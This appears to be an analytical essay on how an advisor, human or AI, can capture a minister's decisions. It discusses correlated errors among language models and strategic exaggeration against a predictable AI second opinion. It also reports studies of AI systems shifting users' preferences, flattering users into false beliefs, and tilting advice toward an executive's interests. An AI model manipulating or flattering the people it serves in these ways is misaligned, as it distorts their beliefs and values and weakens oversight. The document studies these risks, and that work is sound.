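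A harder case is an advisor who tells the minister, accurately, that the ministry's economists are usually wrong when they disagree with him. Nguyen accepts that wide distrust is sometimes correct, as it was for an anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise. He objects to discrediting people because they are outsiders, whatever their actual worth. The advisor is not doing that if he bases his remark on the economists' record.

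It can still do her serious harm. Suppose the economists, like the minister on her own, are right on 60 decisions in 100, while the advisor is right on 90. As in her case, they are wrong in 36 of their 42 disagreements with him, so his remark is true. But they are right on six of the ten decisions he gets wrong, so if she stops reading their papers, she loses the warning of most of his mistakes. The remark can also stop being true if the ministry hires better economists, and a minister who no longer reads their work will not find out.

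Her colleagues can ask her what would change her opinion of the economists. If she says that they forecast growth badly but understand bank funding, and that two years of good forecasts would improve her opinion, she has probably learned something true about them. If she expects them to be wrong about everything and treats each disagreement with them as further proof that they are, the advisor has put her in an echo chamber, even if everything he told her was accurate.

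### What makes an alternative usable

A ministry with a long list of outside experts may still have nobody who can check the advisor. A usable alternative is a source that is competent on the question and independent of the advisor, that the minister can reach in time, and whose answer could change her decision.

Small obstacles can discourage people from consulting a source. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*) ran a forecasting game in which 69 participants could get an extra recommendation, labelled as coming from a personal AI, by typing a code within a time limit. They got it in 51 per cent of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25 per cent when it had ten. Twenty participants never got it. The forecasting tasks also changed with the codes, so code length may not explain the whole drop.

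A source can be competent without being as good as the advisor. The economists in the example above are much worse than he is and still catch six of his ten errors. But a source that is right only half the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than guessing.

A second source can easily lose its independence by seeing the first source's answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) argues that a second reasoner helps only if it fails differently from the first, and cites an analysis of 58 cases from a medical trial. When the AI system answered after the clinician, it listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first. The forecasters should therefore write their opinion before they see the advisor's. The minister can also destroy independence by choosing experts because they agree with him. Nguyen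 points out that agreement within such a group proves little, since the selection guaranteed it.

The minister's own judgment is a further check, and advice can weaken it too. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. On questions that an AI model got wrong, groups of three people without help were right 36.7 per cent of the time, while groups who saw candidate answers from a model were right 20.6 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the help caused the difference.

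Finally, an opinion that arrives after the minister has announced her decision changes nothing.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that two sources each err on 10 per cent of decisions. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1 per cent. If their errors are correlated, let *e* be the error rate of each source and *ρ* the correlation, which is zero for unrelated errors and one for sources that always err together. Then:

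P(both wrong) = *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

The last column of the table assumes that each decision has only two options.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of the first source's errors that the second avoids | Chance that they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If the second source's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the advisor's, it catches half as many of the advisor's errors as an independent source would, and the minister should be much less reassured when the two agree.

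Even a weak correlation between an advisor's errors and a decision-maker's matters. Amoei and colleagues imagine a hospital where clinicians err on 9.5 per cent of cases and an AI system on 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71 per cent of cases. In the example, both are wrong on 1.5 per cent, so a correlation of only about 0.1 doubles the number of errors that nobody catches.

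It is also very hard to establish that two sources are independent. At the error rates in the hospital example, a truly independent pair would pass the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose only 3 per cent of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent of the time with 20,000. The minister has made only forty major decisions, so her colleagues will have to judge independence mainly from how the sources work, including which data they use and whom they talk to.

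### Whether another AI system is independent

If the advisor is an AI system, the easiest second opinion to get is from another company's system. Most measurements suggest that this is a poor check. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

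Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by a standard formula makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Using models from different developers may do very little to make errors more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

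Forecasting is closer to what the minister needs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about future events, all since resolved, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro puts the usual figure among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The models were already old by 2026. The correlation also probably overstates how far they share biases. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because the same events surprised them both.

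Some pairs do err independently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks. In Kohli's study, a Claude and a Gemini model had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. The versions, tasks and measures differed, so a ministry cannot apply either figure to bank rescues. Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a possible way to choose a pair. They used a compression program to measure how many patterns two models share in their writing. Among 38 models, pairs that shared fewer patterns tended to give the same wrong answers less often, although the relationship was modest.

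An average correlation can also understate how often every model is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all fifteen models in a pool were wrong together on about 3 per cent of questions, far more often than their average correlation implied. If the same holds for economic advice, a panel of AI systems would be least useful on the few decisions that every system gets wrong.

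People seem to be better checks on AI than other AI systems are. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between two models. If those correlations held for sources that each err 10 per cent of the time, a person and a model would both be wrong on 4.7 per cent of decisions, and two models on 6.4 per cent. Both figures are well above the 1 per cent expected if the errors were independent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found that people and models make correlated forecasting errors, and that instructing a model to be contrarian did not reliably help.

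### An advisor who expects a second opinion

A competent and independent source can still fail as a check if the advisor knows what it will tell the minister. Liu and Sinchaisri model this with a decision-maker who has to estimate a number. She receives a recommendation from an advisor and, with probability *p*, also consults a personal AI. She averages what she has, giving more weight to the sources she trusts more. The advisor can put the same question to the same AI, so he knows its answer. He chooses his recommendation to bring her estimate as close as possible to a target, which may be the truth or a number that suits him better.

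Let *t* be the weight she gives the AI relative to the combined weight of the advisor and her own prior view. If she has no prior view, the advisor's best figure is:

target + Δ × (target − AI's figure), where Δ = *pt* / ((1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*)

Suppose a bank's assets are worth 100 million. The AI values them correctly, but the advisor wants the minister to believe they are worth 120 million. She trusts him and the AI equally, so *t* is 1.

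| Chance that she consults the AI | Advisor's figure (millions) | Her estimate if she consults it | Her estimate if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | – | 120 |
| 50% | 124 | 112 | 124 |
| 90% | 134 | 117 | 134 |
| 100% | 140 | 120 | – |

He exaggerates more when she is more likely to consult the AI. As her trust in the AI increases, his exaggeration first grows, because he has more to offset, and then shrinks. If she trusts the AI very heavily, he would need an enormous exaggeration to move her, and that would ruin his plan whenever she didn't consult it. The turning point is at *t* = 1 / √(1 − *p*), or about 1.4 when she consults the AI half the time. If she always consults it, that risk disappears and there is no turning point.

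A minister therefore gains nothing by always checking with an AI that her advisor can predict. Her estimate is still 120 million, as if she had never checked. The advisor does worst when he cannot tell whether she will consult the AI, but even then she gains little. If she consults it half the time, her estimate averages 118 million.

Liu and Sinchaisri show that the advisor can offset only the part of the second opinion he can predict. He therefore misses his target more often when he can't predict it, for instance because it comes from an economist he has never met, but he can still get what he wants on average. If the minister always asks the economist, who is equally likely to answer 90 or 110 million, the advisor can say 140 million. The minister's estimate will then be 115 or 125 million, which averages to the 120 million the advisor wants.

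Asking why the two figures are so far apart would protect the minister, but the decision-maker in the model never does this. A gap of 40 million between competent sources is a reason to see both sets of calculations rather than split the difference. Having to show his calculations would also penalize the advisor for exaggerating. In an extension of the model with such penalties, he exaggerates less. If they lowered his figure from 140 to 120 million, a minister who always consulted the AI would arrive at 110 million.

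An honest advisor might do the same thing for a good reason. If the AI wrongly values the assets at 80 million, he can say 120 so that the minister arrives at the true figure of 100. In one part of their game, Liu and Sinchaisri tested recommendations designed to cancel the personal AI's error like this. Participants' final forecasts were off by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the recommendation was unadjusted, but the estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit. In an earlier part, when participants saw both recommendations, they still gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight, which made them harder to influence than someone with no view. Even if the tactic works, the advisor has given the minister a number he does not believe, and she would weigh it differently if she knew. He should tell her instead that he thinks the AI is wrong.

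### Whether weaker sources are worth keeping

One objection is that the minister is better off without the weaker sources, and for individual decisions there is good evidence for this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* proves that extra information can make decisions worse when people treat overlapping sources as independent, although it never harms an ideal reasoner. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the vote did not always select it. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, human answers and measures of a model's confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers in hindsight, the results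 averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone.

The objection holds for consulting a weaker source, but the minister also benefits from being able to consult one. As long as the advisor is right 90 times in 100 and the forecasters 75 times, she should normally follow him. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a bank will secretly hire him next year, after which he will be right only 50 times in 100. If she notices and still has the forecasters, she can follow them and make 75 right decisions in 100, instead of the 60 she would make alone. Keeping them therefore adds 15 right decisions in 100 if the bank hires him, or 1.5 on average once the 10 per cent chance is included, even if she never follows them while he is sound. For a ministry that decides on bank rescues, that gain could easily be worth the forecasters' salaries.

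This depends on her noticing, which she can't do without something to compare his advice with. The forecasters could write down their own answer to every fifth major decision before they see his. She would normally still follow his advice, but when the two answers were far apart, she would ask both sides for their reasons. This would yield only eight comparisons in three years, so they should also record forecasts of monthly figures such as tax receipts. The forecasters would stay in practice, and the advisor would know that she could turn to someone else.

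The minister need not keep every weak source as a backup to the advisor. A consultant who only rewords the advisor's forecasts could not replace him if he went wrong. Treating the consultant's agreement as further evidence would be like believing a headline more firmly with each identical copy of the newspaper, a comparison Nguyen borrows from Wittgenstein. The minister should stop paying such a consultant.

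## When decisions depart from what the principal would endorse on reflection

When the minister took office, she wanted to hold down the cost of debt without cutting pensions. Suppose that three years later she wants to cut them. Her advisor has no hidden aim, she still hears from the ministry's forecasters, and she is very pleased with her decisions. Her colleagues cannot tell whether he has taught her something about public finance or replaced her priorities with his own.

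Anyone checking for capture could look for a gap between a minister's decisions and her reflective interests, meaning what she would endorse after informed reflection that her advisor does not control. They would first have to decide which version of her counts, because the minister of three years ago, the minister of today and a better-informed minister may all disagree.

### Why contentment proves little

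The principal's present wishes are the easiest to find out, but an advisor may have produced them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes an AI that can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first and rates the experience at −100, but it turns him into a contented conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximises his moment-to-moment approval, its total is −100 after one round, 0 after two and +100 after three, so it will convert him if it expects to deal with him for at least three rounds.

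Even when nobody has manipulated a principal, her present wishes can be a poor guide to what she would endorse on reflection. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Similarly, a minister might tell her advisor in January to hold her to a spending limit, then be furious when he does so in October. He is frustrating her present wishes, but this is hardly capture, because he is doing what she asked.

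Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test for *nudges*, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A nudge passes if people would later judge that it made them better off, given time to think, all the relevant evidence and freedom from irrational habits of thought. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives a counterexample in which a government nudges someone who prefers to stay childless into adopting. The new parent soon loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. But the government steered them toward a life they had not wanted, knowing that this life would change their values.

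Some people would approve of whatever they ended up choosing. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes the economist Robert Sugden's discussion of Thomas, a patient who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor steers him. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, puts such cases in a separate category, where people would be content with more than one outcome or the nudge itself produces their later preferences. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no single answer for some life-changing decisions. If the minister would have been just as pleased had her advisor talked her into protecting pensions, her pleasure at cutting them is no evidence that he advised her well.

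### What a fully informed minister would want

The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more demanding standard. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) restates it as the view that something is good for a person if an idealised version of her, fully rational and fully informed, would want her actual self to desire it. The reference to her actual self matters because a minister who negotiates poorly needs a simpler rescue plan than her idealised self could manage.

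Railton's standard deals well with false beliefs. If the minister favours the cut only because her advisor overstated how long pensioners will live, her idealised self would know the true figure. The standard is less helpful if three years of briefings have weakened her concern for pensioners, because more information might not restore it.

The requirement of full rationality is also open to interpretation. Pettigrew discusses a worker who could pay £200 a month into a pension instead of £140, but cares much less about life after retirement than about life now. Whether an idealised version of the worker would pay more depends on whether it is irrational to discount the future so heavily, and theorists disagree about that. A minister who weighs thirty years of interest payments against this year's budget faces the same question. If her advisor is allowed to define rationality, he can reach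 almost any conclusion he likes about what she would endorse.

Connie Rosati criticised accounts like Railton's in 1995, and Norlin (1995) reviewed her two main arguments. One is that a person may not care what her idealised self wants for her. For example, suppose a woman who freely points out her friends' faults has no empathy. Her idealised self would need empathy to understand fully how her remarks hurt them, so she may not care about that self's wishes. Rosati holds that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about.

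Rosati also doubts that the idealised self makes sense. Living a life of sympathy or a life of obtuseness changes how a person judges that life, so choosing between them is unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream. Someone changeable enough to appreciate both lives fully would have no settled personality from which to prefer one.

Norlin replies that Rosati does not prove such a person impossible, and that her arguments apply only to full information. He thinks she might accept an account based on all the information a person is capable of taking in. The minister's colleagues also need this weaker standard, because they are considering a decision about pensions rather than choosing a life for her. They want to know what she would decide if she were calm, had read the ministry's tables and had heard a good case for each side, but the advisor may have chosen those tables.

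### How the desire arose

Another philosopher, John Christman, judges whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire by looking at how it developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) quotes Christman's original conditions. The person must not have resisted the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. Christman's 2009 version puts more weight on *alienation*. The person must be able to reflect on how the desire arose without feeling that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life, and nothing may distort that reflection.

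If the minister learns that she came to favour the cut because her advisor showed her how fast the population was ageing, she probably won't mind. If she learns instead that he brought up pensions only on days when the newspapers had attacked her, because she was easier to frighten then, she may disown her desire for the cut. Christman's test can therefore distinguish between two ministers who want the same thing and know the same facts about pensions, while present preferences and Railton's standard cannot. The test also resembles Lord Eldon's question in 1807 about how the giver's intention was produced.

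However, a person can feel alienated from a good conclusion. The minister might recoil from a sound argument about debt on discovering that it came from a banker she despises. Her alienation gives her a reason to look at the argument again, but does not prove it wrong. A more serious problem for detecting capture is that she may feel no alienation if an advisor has convinced her that fear is how serious people learn. Christman excludes distorted reflection, but someone then has to decide what counts as distortion.

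### Lukes on power over what people want

In the 1950s and 1960s, the political scientist Robert Dahl and his followers measured power by recording who won open disputes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep disputes off the agenda. In the second edition of *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2005) argues that A can also exercise power over B by "influencing, shaping or determining his very wants", and that the most effective power prevents conflict from arising. By Dahl's measure, an advisor has no power over a minister who always agrees with him, because there is no dispute for him to win.

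Lukes defines power as A affecting B against B's interests. If A has shaped what B wants, these interests cannot simply be B's current wants. Lukes therefore appeals to *real interests*, which are what B would choose under conditions of relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A's power. He leaves it to B to identify them, partly because he sees that the idea could otherwise seem to license paternalistic tyranny.

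Lukes defines a person's real interests as what they would choose under conditions of relative autonomy. Benton pointed out that the person is not actually choosing under those conditions and may never do so, which leaves an observer to work out what they would choose and so to identify their interests. Hay complained that Lukes treats people as dupes whom an academic can correct from an ivory tower. The minister could make a similar complaint if colleagues who lost the argument about pensions announced that their position had been in her real interests all along.

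In his reply, Lukes concedes that there is no definitive list of real interests. What counts as a real interest depends on what an observer is trying to explain, and the observer has to justify that choice. But he insists that nobody can claim that power shapes people's wants without taking a standpoint outside those wants. He also denies that it is condescending to recognise that power can mislead people, and adds that it only ever misleads them partly.

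Lukes's best evidence concerns people whose circumstances actually changed. He cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose members quickly stopped approving of traditions of deference. He finds such evidence compelling if one can show that no third party was pressuring the women.

The reply shows that it makes sense to talk about real interests, but it is much less help to an observer trying to identify a particular person's. People's actual choices after their circumstances change are far better evidence than guesses about what they would choose. The minister's colleagues should try to get such evidence before they claim to know her interests better than she does.

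### The circularity problem

All these standards rely at some point on the minister's own reflection, and the advisor may already have influenced it. The problem has five steps:

1. To find out whether the advisor has captured the minister, her colleagues ask whether she would endorse her decisions on reflection.
2. When she reflects, she uses the information and the values that she has.
3. Over three years, the advisor has shaped both.
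4. Her endorsement may therefore be a product of the influence that her colleagues are trying to test.
5. So her endorsement cannot show by itself that his influence was legitimate.

Defining a decision-maker's reflective interests as what she would endorse after reflection that the advisor *does not control* avoids circularity in theory. In practice, her colleagues still have to find such reflection. They need only reduce this advisor's influence on it, because parents, teachers and newspapers shape everyone's values and no reflection is free of all influence. Lukes quotes a critic who warned that trying to imagine people free of all power leads to a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena".

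The minister's endorsement of her decisions should reassure her colleagues slightly, but they should take any regret seriously. Suppose they put the chance of capture at 20 per cent. They think that a well-served minister would endorse her decisions 90 times in 100, and a captured one 80 times in 100. If she endorses them, the chance of capture falls only to 18 per cent. If she disowns them, it rises to 33 per cent.

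The pattern of her approval also cannot show whether the influence was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence on Bob may look desirable if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. If Bob gets statistics lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and dreads them before the first one but loves them ever after, his ratings are the same, but most people would say that he has learned something.

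### Old aims, outside advice and time away

The minister's colleagues could compare her decisions with aims she recorded before she met the advisor, since he cannot have shaped those. But they would be wrong to treat the early record as final. Carroll and colleagues show that an AI that serves only a person's initial preferences can lock them in. If someone was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI recorded his preferences, it will pull him back if he starts to change his mind.

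Serving a person's old aims can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. An AI faithful to his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

The minister may have promised to protect pensions when the ministry's forecasts made them look affordable. If new figures show that keeping the promise would mean closing schools, she has a good reason to change her mind, although she would look corrupted if judged by the early record. The record would be fairer to her if it also included her reasons and what would make her reconsider. If she wrote that a one-fifth rise in pension costs would make her reconsider, and costs have since risen that much, the change is probably her own. But she could not have written down how she would respond to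 an argument she had not yet heard.

Alternatively, she could reconsider the cut with economists who do not know the advisor and who choose their own evidence. This would end his control over her information, but not his influence on her values. Benton's objection to Lukes applies here too, since an observer who frees B from A's power may not notice that B is now under C's. Suppose the economists have defended the pension system for twenty years and talk her out of the cut in a week. Her colleagues might conclude that the new advice had freed her from the advisor's influence, when the economists had actually argued her out of something true she had learned from him. They should pay less attention to which side she ends up on than to whether she can answer the other side's best objection.

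A period without the advisor, say six weeks, would show whether the minister's views depend on his presence. Carroll and colleagues examine a similar standard, which judges an AI's conduct by the preferences people would have had without it, and so gives up any improvement the AI could have made to those preferences. People also forget good arguments as well as bad ones during time away. If the minister drifts back to opposing the cut, the advisor's influence may have faded, or she may no longer remember the calculation. Her colleagues could find out which by giving her his written figures to read without him. If she still favours the cut after six weeks, that does not show his influence was legitimate, because a false belief can last as long as a true one. Benton also asked how anyone would know that enough of A's power had gone, and six weeks may be too short after three years.

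Combining the standards does not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals allows an AI to influence a person only if every version of that person who could result would consider the outcome at least as good as having no AI. This rule would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories but also deny him the statistics lessons. Pettigrew considers a similar rule for nudges, which requires approval both before and after the nudge, and finds that it does not fully solve the problem either.

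The minister's colleagues do not need a perfect rule, because they can ask her questions. If her early aims, the outside economists and her views after six weeks all support the cut, her colleagues can stop worrying. If these conflict, they should ask her how she changed her mind. A captured minister may be able to recite the advisor's case, so they would learn more by giving her a related problem that he has never discussed with her, such as pensions for judges. Someone who has learned a way of reasoning can apply it to a new case, and will sometimes reach a conclusion that her teacher would dislike.

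### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Nobody has measured how often advisors change leaders' values in this way. The largest body of evidence on a related question concerns ordinary users of an AI system. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

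On their definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might falsely persuade her that the forest is scrubland. It might describe the forest accurately but press her to rank economic needs above nature, which is not what she really believes. Or she might ask it to write her public comment and submit something that does not express her position. Deferring to an AI or losing a skill does not count as disempowerment unless it leads to one of these results.

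Sharma and colleagues faced a version of the circularity problem, because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone authentically values. They therefore measured mainly the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to it. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation exercise, more than 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The table gives the rates of severe potential from Anthropic's summary of the study.

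| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Rate of severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. In Anthropic's chart, the rate for legal and government matters is about 3 per cent.

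Sharma and colleagues also looked for four *amplifying factors*, which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to its authority in 1 in 3,900. Potential disempowerment was more common where these factors were more severe.

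In most of the worrying conversations, users asked the AI what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. The AI did not push reluctant users in these conversations. The most common way it could distort users' beliefs was to flatter them by agreeing with what they already suspected.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had higher approval rates than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that was not their own, but stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

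This supports the view that contentment proves little, at least about beliefs. People who hold a false belief usually do not know it is false, and most of the misled users whom Sharma and colleagues identified in the main sample kept their false beliefs. The low ratings for distorted actions and values are less informative, because the researchers often recognised these cases by the user's expressions of regret. A user who sent an AI-drafted message and never noticed that it was unlike her would not have appeared among these cases.

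The study measures the potential for distortion in consumer chats, not the capture of leaders. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow anyone for three years. They found signs of actually distorted beliefs in only 0.048 per cent of conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, and of distorted value judgments in none. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following an AI's advice may not go back and tell it. Unlike most of these users, a minister has staff and opponents who will tell her when she is wrong, but she also makes far more decisions that affect other people.

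### The person and the office

Even one person's interests can conflict. Lukes gives the example of devout Christians who refuse life-saving treatment because they believe accepting it would damn them. With a minister, there is also a division between what she would endorse for herself and what her office requires.

An advisor can serve an elected official loyally while working against her institution. Suppose he recommends delaying a bank rescue until after the election. He tells her that the delay will cost the public two billion but should save her seat, and he shows her all the figures. She would agree to the delay if fully informed. She does not feel alienated from her wish to win, which she has had since her first campaign. His advice is good by every standard that concerns only her as a person.

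If an official knowingly accepts forecasts tilted toward her re-election, her advisor has not captured her. She is directing the decision and misusing her office with his help, and her colleagues should hold them both responsible. But if he tilts the forecasts without telling her, much as the models in So and Imas's experiment favoured a chief executive's bonus, she has not chosen the aim her decisions serve. Even if she were delighted to find out, that would not excuse him, because she has no right to trade public money for votes.

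Serving the office well may also hurt the person who holds it. An advisor who insists that she publish a gloomy forecast a month before polling day has done his job, even if she loses the election because of it and never forgives him.

As with the reliance standard in Anthropic's constitution, her colleagues should therefore ask what she would endorse as the holder of her office, taking her mandate as given. The mandate includes the laws that define her powers, parliament's instructions and, less strictly, her promises to voters. Taking it as given also helps with the circularity problem, because the advisor cannot have shaped a law that parliament passed before he arrived.

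But mandates are vague, and an advisor can abuse one, as Lukes's critics feared observers would abuse the idea of real interests. A mandate to keep public finances sound, for example, is compatible with lower pensions, higher taxes or more debt. Suppose the advisor believes that a finance ministry exists to keep borrowing down. He exaggerates the risks of every loan the minister proposes, and sincerely considers himself loyal to the institution. If the law leaves the level of borrowing to her, he is substituting his judgment for hers. He should tell her where he thinks the law limits her, and give her honest figures for any choice within those limits. If he thinks she is about to break the law, he should object in writing and, if she persists, go to someone with the authority to stop her.

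## Which of the four signs are needed, and whether good advice can be capture

The four signs can appear separately, so the minister's colleagues need to know how many to look for. They also need to know whether an advisor who serves her well can have captured her.

### Six advisors

Six invented advisors show how the signs can separate.

- The *open lobbyist* works for the banks and says so. He makes a one-sided case for a rescue, and the minister compares it with other evidence.
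- The *paid advisor* recommends a rescue because the bank secretly pays him. The rescue happens to be justified.
- The *flatterer* only wants the minister to like him, as everyone in the ministry knows. He makes her rely on him with praise and reminders of her old mistakes. His advice is excellent on debt but worse than her own judgment on bank rescues, and she now follows him on both.
- The *emergency expert* is the only person who understands the contracts of a bank that is failing on a Sunday night. The minister does what he recommends until the markets open.
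- The *protective advisor* exaggerates the financial danger of cutting pensions, because he secretly believes that the minister would never forgive herself for the cut. With honest figures and time to think, she would have decided against it anyway.
- The *uncheckable advisor* is scrupulous and nearly always right. His methods have become so advanced that nobody, inside or outside the ministry, can tell any longer whether his advice is good.

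| Advisor | Concealed agenda | Cultivated dependence | Crowding out | Divergence from reflective interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open lobbyist | No | No | No | No |
| Paid advisor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Flatterer | No | Yes | No | On rescues |
| Emergency expert | No | No | For one night | No |
| Protective advisor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uncheckable advisor | No | No | Yes | No |

### Counting the signs

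If capture required all four signs, none of these advisors would have captured the minister. Patricia Greenspan similarly treats manipulation as a hybrid of coercion and deception, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some manipulators only apply pressure and others only deceive. The same objection applies to requiring all four signs for capture. An advisor who secretly steered the minister's decisions in a bank's favor for ten years would not count as having captured her if he never undermined her confidence.

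If any one sign were enough, five of the six would have captured her, including the expert who gave up a Sunday night to help. Joel Rudinow defined manipulation this way, as influence either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Such definitions cover many kinds of cases but don't show what the cases have in common.

The choice between these rules also affects how often the minister's colleagues are wrong. Suppose they find each sign in 10 of every 100 good advisory relationships and in 70 of every 100 captures, and that the signs occur independently.

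| Rule | Good advisors wrongly accused | Captures detected |
|---|---|---|
| All four signs | 0.01% | 24% |
| At least two signs | 5% | 92% |
| Any one sign | 34% | 99% |

One problem with requiring two signs is that the signs are not independent in real cases. A minister who has lost her forecasters will probably rely more on her advisor, so the second sign may add little evidence to the first. Another problem is that the rule would catch only the flatterer among the six advisors, and miss both the man a bank is paying and the man nobody can check.

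### Capture as a cluster concept

Some philosophers have given up looking for features that every case of manipulation shares. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word has "combinatorial vagueness". Manipulation tends to involve deceptiveness, pressure and appeals to non-rational impulses, among other things, but none of these is necessary or sufficient.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) developed this idea further by treating manipulation as a cluster concept with no sharp boundary. On his account, an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clearest cases. The relevant features include exploiting someone's psychological vulnerabilities, not being transparent, and differing from what we would expect in the situation. He also thinks a metaphor holds the concept together, because when we see an influence as manipulation, we see someone operating a person like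 a machine.

The clearest case of capture would be an advisor who secretly works for a bank, has destroyed the minister's confidence, has driven out her forecasters and has made her decisions serve the bank. Other advisors would resemble him to different degrees. This agrees with Moss and Carpenter's view that capture is a matter of degree, and it explains why people can be sure about the extremes but still argue about the middle.

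However, the minister's colleagues can't tell what is wrong from how closely an advisor resembles the clearest case. The paid advisor and the uncheckable advisor each share one feature with it. If the features count equally, both are equally close to that case, even though one deserves dismissal and the other has done nothing blameworthy. Giving the features different weights would let an accuser choose weights that suit the accusation.

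Anne Barnhill argues that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than isolating the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. D'Ambrosio, in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, suggests that definitions keep failing because people use the word "manipulation" for several closely related concepts. These concepts cover the same ordinary cases but differ on the unusual ones that interest philosophers.

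D'Ambrosio's suggestion fits capture better than the cluster view does, because the problems with the paid advisor and the uncheckable advisor differ more in kind than in degree. The minister's colleagues should follow Barnhill and ask what troubles them in each case. The uncheckable advisor is the hardest to assess, because they may be uneasy about him even though his advice is excellent.

### Raz on deference that helps

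The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known argument that such deference can be legitimate, and later revised and defended it in *The Problem of Authority* (Raz 2006). He asked how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to another person's, and answered that an authority has to serve the people who obey it. He called this the service conception of authority.

*The Service Conception* sets out two of the conditions. The *normal justification thesis* requires that a person conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow the authority than by not trying. The *independence condition* requires that conforming to those reasons be better, in the matter at hand, than deciding for oneself.

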